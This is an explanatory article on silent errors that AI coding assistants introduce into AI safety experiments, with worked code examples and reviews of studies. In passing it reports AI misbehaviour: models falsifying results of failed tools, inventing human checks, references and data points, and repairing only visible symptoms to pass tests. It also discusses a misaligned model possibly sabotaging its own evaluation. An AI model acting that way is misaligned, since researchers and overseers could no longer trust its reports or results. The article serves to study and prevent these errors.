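# Errors in AI Safety Research Whose Code and Analysis Are Written by AI Assistants

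## How AI assistants are used in safety research and where errors enter

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers give a model a set of requests or tasks, record what it does, and count how often it behaves well or badly. AI systems now write a large part of the code for these experiments, and they increasingly run the analysis and draft the paper. Some of their mistakes stop the program and are fixed within minutes, but others let it run and produce a table of believable numbers, leading to a conclusion that the experiment does not support.

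Researchers use two kinds of AI tool for this work. A coding assistant writes or edits code at a person's request. An agent plans, runs commands, reads the results and continues over many steps with little supervision. The same product can serve as both. For example, Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, can change one function on request or work for hours on a loosely stated goal.

### One experiment, from question to references

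Suppose two researchers want to know whether a new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message) makes a chat model refuse harmful requests more often. They plan to send the model each of 300 harmful requests twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one, and compare the refusal rates.

The team chooses the research question, but an AI assistant can turn it into an experiment plan in about a minute, choosing the model, settings and comparison. Errors can enter at this stage. For example, suppose the team wants to know whether the specific instructions in a new prompt change a model's behavior. If the plan compares the new prompt with no prompt, any difference could come from having instructions at all.

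Then the assistant writes the code that loads the requests, attaches the prompt, calls the model and saves the replies. In a typical error, the code loads the new prompt from its file but never passes it to the model. Both halves of the experiment then run under the old prompt, and the team concludes that the new prompt makes no difference.

An agent can launch the runs itself and restart any that fail. It saves a transcript of each run, a full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions. If 30 of the 300 calls under the new prompt time out, the code might save an empty reply for each. If the next step then counts empty replies as refusals, the measured refusal rate can rise by up to ten percentage points even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

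The next step is scoring, in which a program or AI model called a scorer grades each response, here as "refused" or "complied". The assistant may write a scorer that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that", or it may write instructions for a second model to grade the replies. Phrase matching is risky in this experiment because the new prompt may change how the model words its refusals. The scorer would then miss refusals in one half of the data and catch them in the other.

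The assistant picks a statistical test and writes the code for it. If the team sent each request ten times to average out randomness in the replies, an analysis that treats the resulting 3,000 replies per prompt as independent can give error bars about three times too narrow, because replies to the same request tend to be similar.

Another script produces the figure, and it might read last week's results file. The assistant drafts the text from the code and the conversation so far. It may write that two people checked the scorer by hand on 100 replies when nobody did, because similar papers usually report such a check. Finally, the assistant adds the references. It may invent a paper with a fitting title and plausible authors, or cite a real paper that found something different from what the draft claims.

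### Why a crash is cheap

None of these mistakes stops the program. Each is a silent error, a mistake that produces a plausible output with no crash or warning.

A crash does far less harm than the forgotten system prompt. If the script misspells the name of the requests file, it halts before sending any requests and prints the name of the file it could not find. The assistant reads the message and corrects the name in a minute, before any wrong number is produced. With the forgotten system prompt, the team pays for 600 replies, draws a figure, reports that the prompt does nothing and perhaps drops a prompt that works. Other groups may plan around the result. To find the error, someone has to doubt a number that looks fine and go back to the transcripts.

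Real errors of this type can be very small. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that searches scientific code for them, and gives an example from the published code for a vocoder, a program that synthesises speech. The program accepts a random seed, a number that is supposed to make its random choices repeatable, but never uses it. A researcher who reruns the program with the same seed gets a different division of the data and no indication of why.

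Soergel (2015) pointed out in *Rampant software errors may undermine scientific results* that programmers tend to find the bugs that cause crashes or absurd output while they are still writing the program, so the bugs that survive mostly produce believable output. An AI agent probably strengthens this effect. It runs its own code, reads the error messages and edits until the program finishes, but a program can finish even when the experiment is wrong.

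*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025) surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan in May 2024 and interviewed 14 users. They reported that they most often checked generated code by running it and inspecting the output. They were generally confident that they would catch errors, but their logs contained several unintended changes that could have affected the science. The tools of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so the error rates from that time are out of date, but inspecting the output still cannot expose an error whose output looks right.

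Errors are harder to notice in safety experiments because nobody knows the true refusal rate beforehand, so 78% looks as plausible as 70%. Many safety experiments also find no effect, such as no difference between prompts or no sign of deception, and broken code can easily produce the same result.

### How much of the work has passed to AI

The clearest figures on the use of AI assistants come from one company, Anthropic. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. It says its models can match or outperform skilled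 humans at running a well-specified experiment but are still clearly behind at judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. These figures cover the whole company, most of which does not work on safety, though Anthropic has also tested agents it calls automated alignment researchers on safety problems.

Outside the company, the closest available data on safety researchers' use of AI comes from a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any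 subgroup. These results are weak evidence, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and developers in an earlier METR study overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. Still, social scientists seem to use coding agents much less. In the survey for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), conducted at about the same time, 81% of 1,260 respondents had tried chatbots in research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

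At METR, a safety research organization, Kwa (2026) remarked that "very little code is written by hand these days." Kwa states at the top of the note, which is about researcher productivity, that Claude checked its mathematics but no second human did. Kwa also lists things that people at METR now generate and would never have written by hand, including a complete redo of a project's statistical methods for a single sanity check. AI assistants can introduce errors, but they also make it practical to run some checks that nobody would have bothered with before.

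AI assistants also do some of the checking. A Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge. The company found that such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People eventually noticed the bugs behind those incidents because they broke a product, but a wrong refusal rate causes no such visible failure.

### A model that debugged its own tests

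The best-documented case in safety work itself comes from Anthropic, which publishes a system card with the results of its capability and safety tests before releasing a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, discloses that Anthropic used the model extensively, through Claude Code, to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could in this way influence the system built to measure it.

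Anthropic judged the risk small because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, since the search for misaligned goals was itself an evaluation, but outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model.

Critics objected within days. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said transparency cannot replace oversight, and called for independent evaluators "with real authority". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, did not expect Opus 4.6 to be dangerous but complained that the company was assessing its own work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, collected both reactions in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He added that most of the card consisted of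 Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision, and that outside testers had only days.

Both sides were arguing mainly about sabotage. Anthropic's two reasons, even if sound, don't address ordinary error, because a model with no bad intentions can still misread a results file or repair a test by making it easier to pass. Anthropic's warning in the card that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand" is more relevant to this kind of error. Using Opus 4.6 to debug tests is also a concern because Anthropic admits in the card's summary of findings, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that failed or gave unexpected responses during difficult tasks.

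Nobody has shown that using AI assistants to write code and analysis made a published number wrong, but there is evidence that some errors have reached publication. METR reported in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had privately told it of methodological problems in one published Opus 4.6 experiment, whose score was probably too high. METR said it now considered uncaught problems elsewhere somewhat more likely. It did not attribute the problems to AI-written code, and people can make such errors without AI.

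### Research code before AI

How capable is hard to say, but Soergel tried to estimate it in 2015 for bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. The estimate is a product of five factors:

expected errors per run = lines of code × share of lines executed × errors per line × chance that an error changes the result × chance that the wrong result looks plausible

For a typical medium-sized analysis, Soergel assumed 100,000 lines of code, of which 20% run, with 10 errors per 1,000 lines, a 10% chance that an error matters and a 10% chance that the result still looks plausible. That gives two expected errors, and Soergel put the probability of a wrong output at "effectively 100%", though if errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 86%. For a 1,000-line program that its author had tested thoroughly, with one error per 1,000 lines, Soergel's estimate was 5%. The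 inputs are, as Soergel wrote, "rank speculation". The formula is more useful than the numbers because it separates the ways an assistant could change the expected number of errors.

AI assistants can increase the risk of error by making programs longer. Kwa cites METR's early-2025 trial, in which ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, with a central estimate of roughly 1.83. In Soergel's example of a small, careful analysis, that increase alone would raise the chance of a wrong output from 5% to about 9% if each line were as reliable as before. AI-written lines may well be as reliable, since many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but roughly equal to it by mid-2026. AI use could also change the chance that a wrong output looks plausible. Soergel set this at 50% for the well-tested program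 and 10% for the other example, because testing first removes the bugs that produce implausible output. An agent that debugs until the output looks reasonable also removes those bugs first, but much faster.

One wrong line of code can reverse a study's result, and people made such errors long before AI assistants wrote code. In 2018 the medical journal *JAMA* published a trial of a self-management programme for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. The programme appeared to reduce hospital admissions and emergency visits. *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019) explained that, while preparing the data, the researchers had recoded the two trial groups from "1, 2" to "0, 1" and assigned the new codes the wrong way round. The analyst had run test programs, but their output showed only a variable named "arm", with no label identifying the groups.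 NEJM Journal Watch reported that the corrected analysis showed harm instead of benefit, with patients in the programme having 1.4 hospital or emergency visits for the disease over six months, against 0.7 under usual care.

The same slip in the refusal experiment would lead the team to recommend the worse system prompt, and it would look the same in the data whether a person or an assistant had typed it. So knowing that AI-written research contains errors is not very informative by itself. It is more useful to separate the errors into three kinds. Some seem to be new, such as invented references and invented human checks. Others are old mistakes that now happen more often because there is more code and less time is spent on each line. The rest are no more common than before but are harder to see, because nobody on the team wrote the line that contains them.

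## Code that runs but does not carry out the intended experiment

Silent errors in the code of an experiment fall into roughly six types, though one faulty line can belong to two of them.

### Fallbacks that hide failures

A fallback is code that substitutes a default value when a step fails, so that the program continues. Programmers have good reason to write fallbacks, since a script that sends thousands of requests overnight should not stop because one call timed out. They become a problem when the default value can be mistaken for data.

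```python
def ask(model, request):
    try:
        return call_api(model, request)
    except Exception:            # timeout, overload, expired key...
        return ""

def refused(reply):
    return not complies(reply)   # an empty reply does not comply
```

Each function looks reasonable alone. Together they count every failed call as a refusal.

Suppose a team uses this code to compare two models, A and B, which both truly refuse 70% of harmful requests. Calls to A fail 2% of the time and calls to B fail 20% of the time, perhaps because B's provider has too few servers. If the failures strike at random, the program reports

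measured refusal rate = true rate × (1 − failure rate) + failure rate

- Model A: 0.70 × 0.98 + 0.02 = 70.6%
- Model B: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.20 = 76.0%

The team sees a gap of 5.4 points where none exists, and the model with the less reliable service looks safer. Collecting more data makes the team more likely to accept the false gap as real. With 300 requests per model, the gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which most researchers would put down to chance. With 1,000, it is about 2.7 standard errors, which would be statistically significant on an ordinary test.

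Discarding the failed calls brings both figures back to 70% only if the failures are unrelated to what the model was going to reply. Compliant replies are often longer than refusals, so they may time out more often. In the extreme case where all of B's failures would have been compliant replies, discarding them would leave 70 refusals among 80 replies, or 87.5%. It is safer to repeat failed calls until they succeed and to report how many never did. If the team can't repeat them, it can still calculate that B's true rate is between 56% and 76% and A's is between 68.6% and 70.6%. Those ranges overlap, so the team can't conclude that either model refuses more.

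In tests of dangerous capabilities, a failed call usually counts as a failed task, so the same fallback makes a model look less capable than it is. The error therefore makes the model look safer in both kinds of test.

### A method implemented differently from its description

Sometimes the code does something sensible that is not what the plan specified.

```python
# Plan: count a request as refused only if all five replies refuse
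request_refused = any(refused(r) for r in replies)
```

The second line should use `all`, not `any`. If each reply refuses with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the planned measure would be about 17%, but this code would report 99.8%. Someone would probably question 99.8%, but a mismatch that moved the result by three percentage points would be much harder to spot.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) documents a real example from Idaho National Laboratory. The team used agents to add two validation cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used as fusion fuel, moves through materials. A validation case compares the simulation with published measurements.

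In one case, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 implemented a published model of tritium escaping from an irradiated ceramic as it heats up. Heating repairs some of the defects that trap tritium, and the agent left the term for this repair out of the equation. The simulation ran, but it overestimated the trapped tritium and barely responded to the repair of defects. The original publication was ambiguous about the same term, and the agent reproduced the gap in its code. Automated checks alone did not expose the omission, but human review and extensive testing did.

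In the second case, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had to read data points off a published graph. It ignored some points and made others up, without expressing any doubt about its accuracy, so the team read the points by hand. This error is arguably the worse of the two, because the team judged the simulation against these measurements. Bhave and colleagues still found the agents worth using. They estimate that a comparable case used to take an experienced contributor four to five days and took about six hours with the agents, though they did not run a controlled comparison.

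The omitted term raises the question of who is at fault when a description is incomplete. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a larger scale, using 48 economics and political science papers whose results other researchers had already reproduced. A model extracted a description of each paper's methods, leaving out the numerical results. Agents then had to write the analysis from scratch, given only this description, empty results tables and the original data.

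The agents did well overall. Depending on the combination of model and agent software, between 75% and 91% of their regression coefficients had the same sign as the original, while guessing "positive" every time would have been right for 68%. More than 80% of the best combination's coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the original values.

Where the numbers differed, another agent compared the old code with the new to find the cause. It attributed the largest share of the differences to papers that left out or contradicted something in the original code, and the second largest to errors by the agents. For the strongest agents, their own errors accounted for a fairly small share. These shares are rough, because human auditors agreed that 49 of 53 differences were meaningful but confirmed only 33 of 49 stated causes, and were unsure about 10 more. The share attributed to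 the agents' errors also changed when a different model did the attribution.

In one dataset, the code 200 stood for Democrats, but the paper did not mention this and Claude Code assumed the code was 100. In another, Claude Code took the codes A1 and A2 to mean support for the Democrats when the right codes were A4 and A5. GPT-5.4, running in the open-source agent OpenCode, picked the right codes both times from the same incomplete descriptions. Kohler and colleagues also reran the same agent on the same paper, and between 25% and 32% of the coefficient comparisons differed by more than 1.96 original standard errors.

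A safety researcher's two-sentence prompt to a coding assistant gives far less detail than the methods section of a journal article, so gaps of this type are probably more common in everyday use than in this study. However, the researcher is available to answer questions, while the agents in the study had nobody to ask.

### Invented functions and packages

Language models sometimes write calls to functions that do not exist, or import packages (bundles of code that other programmers have published for reuse) that nobody has ever published. In Python this normally stops the program at once, which makes it one of the cheaper errors. A fallback can make it silent:

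```python
try:
    from refusal_grader import grade    # no such package
except ImportError:
    def grade(reply):
        return "sorry" in reply.lower()
```

A program may only search replies for the word "sorry" while the team believes that a purpose-built grader scored them. A similar error can occur if the AI assistant invents an option, because some libraries ignore option names they do not recognise.

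*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) provides the best recent measurement of invented packages. Churilov, an independent researcher, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the packages in their answers against the public Python and JavaScript registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions referred to packages that did not exist. An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, which used the same questions on models from 2023 and 2024, found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. Open models appear to have caught up, but the best model of 2026 is no better than the best of 2024, which had a rate of 3.59%. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the 2026 rates look too low.

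The models in this study only wrote answers. An agent that tries to install an invented package will usually find that it does not exist, unless somebody has since published one under that name. Attackers can publish packages under these names deliberately, and 104 of the names appeared in all five models' answers. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malicious code. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

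The study's own code ran but did not measure quite what was intended. In Python, the name that a program imports can differ from the name of the package that supplies it, and the first three versions of the paper counted some correct import statements as inventions. Fixing this and checking the live registries instead of old lists lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Churilov also withdrew an explanation for one model's good score. The explanation assumed that the model had run with extended thinking, a setting that gives it time to reason before it answers, but the code had never switched that setting on. These errors show how long such mistakes can survive in a careful study, though they are not evidence about AI-written code.

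Stronger models also invent names. Anthropic describes an example in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected organisations in April 2026. The model wrote a technical tutorial containing a function that did not exist, and the user found the error only after asking for a "triple-check".

### Refactoring that changes behaviour

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Assistants do a lot of it, since research scripts get messy quickly. Suppose the team in the refusal example had tried each request up to three times, and an assistant then moved the loop to another file and changed one word:

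```python
for attempt in range(3):
    reply = ask(model, request)
    if reply:
        continue        # before the refactoring: break
```

With `break`, the loop stops at the first successful call. If 20% of calls fail independently, all three attempts fail for only 0.8% of requests. With `continue`, the program always makes three calls and keeps the last reply, even if that call failed and an earlier one succeeded. The loss goes back up to 20%, and the false gap between the two models returns. The output differs only in its numbers, though the extra calls also cost more.

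In the blog post *LLM Coding Integrity Breach*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025) relays a real case in which a language model changed a "break" to a "continue" while moving code from one file to another. In that program, the change caused an infinite loop and crashed the system, so people noticed.

Existing tests catch many such changes but not all. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) describes a stricter method, which runs the old and new versions of a program on many generated inputs and compares their outputs. Across three datasets, an average of 21.65% of the refactorings that changed behaviour had passed every existing test. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) reviews earlier research on Java and Python code and similarly concludes that a change does not necessarily preserve behaviour just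 because the model presents it as a refactoring. Research scripts often have no tests, so an even larger share of these changes probably goes undetected in them.

### Wrong defaults

Most functions have settings with default values. An assistant that writes or calls such a function can leave a default in place even when it is wrong for the experiment.

```python
def run_test(model, task, context_limit=200_000):
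    ...

run_test(long_context_model, task)   # the model can handle 1,000,000
```

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic disclosed a bug that made its evaluations default to a context of 200,000 tokens, even for models that could handle a million. Context is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, and tokens are short pieces of words. The affected tests measure how well a model performs AI research tasks, and Anthropic had used such tests to rule out dangerous levels of ability. Too small a context can make a model look less capable than it is, so the bug could have led to false reassurance. Anthropic re-ran the tests for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, published updated scores and reported that the changes did not affect its previous decisions. The card does not say whether a person or an AI assistant wrote the code, so the case shows only that a wrong default can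 get into a safety evaluation at a leading company.

Statistical libraries have defaults too. In one of the papers that Kohler and colleagues used, the original analysis reported the Kleibergen–Paap version of the F-statistic (a measure of how much a set of variables explains), but the paper did not name the version. Claude Code used its Python library's default version and got a different number under the same label.

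Wrong defaults may be a small category overall. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted 170 security flaws that agents left in code that passed its tests. Only four (2.4%) were insecure defaults that the agent kept. But those were defaults in existing code, and the study covers only security.

### Scorers that misread responses

A scorer often has to extract a verdict from free text. If it uses a second model as the grader, it also has to parse that model's answer.

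```python
is_harmful = "harmful" in grader_reply.lower()   # also true for "not harmful"
```

If the grader answers "harmful" for 10 replies and "not harmful" for 90, this line counts all 100 as harmful. An independent safety experiment, run mostly by an AI agent and discussed later, also had a parsing flaw.

The blog post *Using Claude Code, May 2026* (okuvshynov, 2026) describes two scoring errors in a small project, a benchmark in which AI-written programs decide whether a file follows the rules of a data format. The scorer at first looked only at the exit code, a number that every program returns when it ends, and treated any nonzero value as a verdict of "invalid". So a program that crashed on an invalid file got credit for a correct answer, just as a failed API call got credit for a refusal. okuvshynov asked Claude Code to make the programs print their verdict instead. Claude Code did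 so but made the scorer ignore the exit code altogether, so a program could print an answer, crash and still pass.

Later, two submissions scored −1, the score for getting every answer wrong, because the programs were timing out and the scorer counted each timeout as an incorrect answer. Claude Code first said the labels must be swapped, which was a reasonable guess for such a score. The cause became clear only after okuvshynov inspected the case by hand and asked Claude Code to reproduce the problem.

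Scoring errors are easier to find when they are large. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used search patterns to find signs of security weaknesses in code. An early version of one pattern also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that weakness about 150-fold. Kraishan corrected the error before publication.

### Why assistants write such code

AI assistants may write code that conceals failures because of how they are trained. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers and partly on programming tasks graded pass or fail by automated tests. Code that crashes scores badly under both methods, but code that catches the error and returns something may score well. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, calls this the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis and sets out to test it with a scanner for code likely to conceal failures, such as a function that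 returns "ok" whether or not it saved the data.

Parris scanned 955 files from AI-written changes and 955 human-written files of the same languages and similar size. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per AI file, 1.8 times the 0.242 per human file, and the rate was higher for AI files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The largest gap in any single check was for error handling, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human ones. Scattered fallbacks were about equally common, with 33 findings in the AI files and 35 in the human ones.

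Parris's results support the claim that AI-written code conceals failures more often, but they are weak evidence about why. Parris designed the scanner around the hypothesis, and not everything it flags is a defect. The human-written files also contained many instances of the same patterns, so models may have learned them from people. Users may also ask for scripts that "don't crash". A proper test of the cause would compare the same model before and after training on human feedback, which Parris lists as future work.

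If training rewards passing tests, agents should do better on tests they can see than on tests they can't. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) provides data on this. It gave coding agents 119 repair and extension tasks from 98 scientific software projects. The agents could see and run public tests. After they submitted their changes, the researchers ran private tests to check whether the changes also worked for other inputs, boundary cases and equivalent descriptions of the same problem.

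The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, scored 96.6% on the public tests and 75.1% on the private ones. It passed every private test on 47.9% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 100% on the public tests and 73.2% on the private ones, and it fully solved 42.0% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues emphasise the drop from 96.6% to 47.9%, but 96.6% is an average score and 47.9% is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every private test, so 75.1% is the fairer comparison. Even so, a researcher who looked only at the public tests would have accepted nearly all of this work, although about half of the solutions failed at least one private test.

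Xu and colleagues then read through the failed attempts and sorted them by cause:

| Model | Tasks fully solved | Wrong scientific concept | Repaired only the visible symptom | Incomplete repair | Did not generalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.9% | 24 | 2 | 21 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.0% | 15 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.3% | 18 | 13 | 21 | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.3% | 20 | 14 | 22 | 21 |
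| GLM-5.2 | 31.9% | 20 | 14 | 24 | 23 |
| Nex N2 | 24.4% | 31 | 14 | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23.5% | 23 | 14 | 48 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 14.3% | 26 | 15 | 33 | 28 |

(Claude Opus 5 had four further failures in which the run itself did not complete properly.)

The training explanation best fits the attempts that repaired only the visible symptom, which make up 98 of the 639 failures in the table, or 15%. Incomplete repairs, in which the agent corrected one part of a program but not the parts that depend on it, account for a third of all failures. Coding to the test is a real problem, but Claude Opus 5, the best model, had only two symptom-only repairs. Its largest group of failures, wrong scientific concepts, was much bigger. In these, the agent had worked from an incorrect definition or model of the thing being studied.

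These results apply only loosely to AI safety research, because 24 of the 119 tasks came from chemistry and one came from computer science. Agents may do better on machine-learning code, which is closer to their developers' own work. ResearchCodeBench (2025) is closer in subject. In its 212 tasks, models implement ideas from machine-learning papers, but this involves writing new code rather than maintaining a large existing program.

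The other explanation is that the researcher's instructions are incomplete. Any plan for an experiment leaves out hundreds of details, such as what to do with an empty reply, and the assistant has to fill them in. A colleague who had worked on the project for months would fill in many of them correctly and ask about some of the others. An assistant that starts each session with only the files and the prompt will tend to choose whatever is most common in similar code. People stop checking these choices partly because they are usually fine.

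Longer instructions do not reliably help. Xu and colleagues compared agents with and without extra scientific background, such as relevant equations and expert advice, on 91 of their tasks. The background raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully solved from 16.5% to 23.1%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's share from 36.3% to 31.9%. Both differences could be due to chance. After reading individual cases, the researchers suspect that the stronger model sometimes fixed on the explanation it had been given and stopped looking for others.

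Bhave and colleagues found that their agents sometimes neglected rules in the project's instruction file during long sessions. For rules that must always hold, the team recommends automatic checks that run whenever someone submits code, because these do not depend on the agent's memory.

### Whether AI-written code has more defects than human code

CodeRabbit's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a sponsored post on the Stack Overflow blog, reports that AI code has 1.7 times as many bugs as human code, based on pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from 470 open-source repositories. CodeRabbit sells automated code review, so it has an obvious interest in a high number. The post also reports 75% more logic and correctness errors in the AI pull requests, or 194 per hundred. These errors are the relevant ones for research code because, as CodeRabbit points out,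 they can look like reasonable code until a reviewer works through them.

Academic studies of what happens after a project accepts the code are more favourable to AI. Kraishan followed 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and counted how often maintainers reverted, or undid, a change within 90 days of accepting it. They reverted 11.5% of the human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by an agent called Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate, though the sample for Claude Code was only 267. The choice of agent therefore mattered more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

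Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 accepted agent changes with the same number of human ones in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely as the human ones to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined files in which a person had fixed a bug. AI agents had made the change before the fix less often than their share of all changes would predict, at 0.33 times the expected rate for Claude Code and 0.56 times for Aider.

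The size of the changes may explain part of the disagreement with CodeRabbit. A longer change has room for more defects, and the median Claude Code pull request in Kraishan's data changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026), a study of 1,210 bug fixes by agents, found that differences between agents in the number of quality problems largely disappeared after adjusting for the amount of code changed. It also concluded that a project's acceptance of a change is not a reliable sign of its quality. People also tend to give agents well-defined tasks, which would lower the agents' bug rates in all of these studies.

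The academic results are also less independent than they look. Kraishan, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, and *Beyond Bug Fixes* all use the same collection of agent pull requests, AIDev. Parris also took the AI-written files from AIDev, and found that the AI code was worse. The agents in Kraishan's data are more than a year old, and current ones are much stronger.

A single ratio also doesn't show how the kinds of problems differ. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that code from three models was simpler and more repetitive than human code. The models' code had fewer maintainability problems but more unused code, leftover debugging code and serious security holes. Leftover debugging code is harmless in many programs, but in an experiment it could be a line, added for a quick trial, that keeps only the first ten requests.

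For research, the main weakness of the favourable studies is that reverts and bug fixes record only the defects somebody noticed. Linters, which scan code for suspicious patterns, and runtime checks can find some of the rest. But if the team in the refusal example publishes its 5.4-point gap and moves on, nobody will revert the code, and it would count as defect-free by these studies' measures.

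## Wrong statistical analysis

An experiment can run as planned and still produce a wrong result if the analysis is wrong. When AI assistants make analysis errors, they usually pass the wrong data to a statistical library, run the wrong test or draw the wrong conclusion from the output. They seldom get the arithmetic wrong, because the libraries they call are well tested.

### Wrong columns, lost rows and unsuitable tests

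A results file may have several columns that could be the right one to analyze, such as the scorer's grade, a corrected grade for replies that a person checked, and a yes-or-no column derived from the grade. An assistant that sees only the column names can pick the wrong one.

Even when an analysis uses the correct column, its result may depend on an arbitrary cut-off. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied why training a model on bad advice in a narrow area can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. A judge model rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. But the judge used only about ten different scores, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. A slightly different cut-off could have changed the rate a lot, which is one reason Nadaf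 relied mainly on another measure.

An analysis can also lose rows that nobody decided to remove. Many statistical functions skip any row with a missing value, and joining two tables can drop rows that have no match. Suppose the team in the refusal experiment joins the model's replies to a table of request categories, and the join drops 60 of the 300 requests because their IDs are formatted differently in the two tables. If the model refuses half of those 60 and 75% of the rest, the true refusal rate is 70%, but the rate calculated from the joined table is 75%.

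Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found a milder version of this when agents tried to reproduce a published study of immigration and support for social policy. In one year's survey data, an income of 999,996 meant "no answer". The study left out how to handle this value, along with three other choices about the sample. The agents made different reasonable guesses, so the number of respondents varied by up to about 1,000 between runs. When given the original code, the agents reproduced the results exactly.

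An assistant may also use the standard test when the experiment's design requires a different one. The refusal experiment sends the same 300 requests under both system prompts. Suppose the model refuses 210 requests under the old prompt and 225 under the new one. The standard test, which assumes two separate groups, gives z ≈ 1.4, where z is the difference divided by its standard error and values above about 2 usually count as significant. But if 20 requests changed from compliance to refusal and only 5 changed the other way, a paired test gives z = (20 − 5) / √25 = 3, so a team relying on the standard test would drop a prompt that works.

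Some wrong tests are harder to recognise. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents re-analyse ten published papers from a management journal. One agent labelled an invalid procedure a randomisation test. Another built a placebo test, which checks for an effect where the treatment should have had none, but the real effect had leaked into it. A separate reviewing agent caught both errors, which Gao and Xiao note would have produced plausible numbers.

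### Repeated samples treated as independent

Treating repeated replies to the same prompt as independent makes error bars too narrow. Suppose a team samples 20 replies to each of 50 prompts. The file has 1,000 rows, and most statistical functions treat each row as an independent observation by default. But if the model has refused a request in all of the first 15 replies, the next five will add very little information.

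Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a formula from Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to the problem:

design effect = 1 + (samples per prompt − 1) × correlation within prompts

With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 rows therefore carry as much information as 1,000 / 10.5 ≈ 95 independent ones. For a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of independent observations. Suppose the team compares two conditions of this size, each with its own 50 prompts, and finds a difference of 6 percentage points:

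| | Rows treated as independent | With the design effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample per condition | 1,000 | 95 |
| Standard error of each rate | 1.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 2.2 points | 7.2 points |
| z for a 6-point difference | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2 to 10 points | −8 to 20 points |

The first analysis finds a clear effect (p ≈ 0.007). The second finds a difference that chance would produce about two times in five.

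Collecting more replies to the same 50 prompts would barely help. At this correlation, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 50 / 0.5 = 100 independent replies, and the team already has the equivalent of 95. One reply to each of 1,000 different prompts would give 1,000 independent replies.

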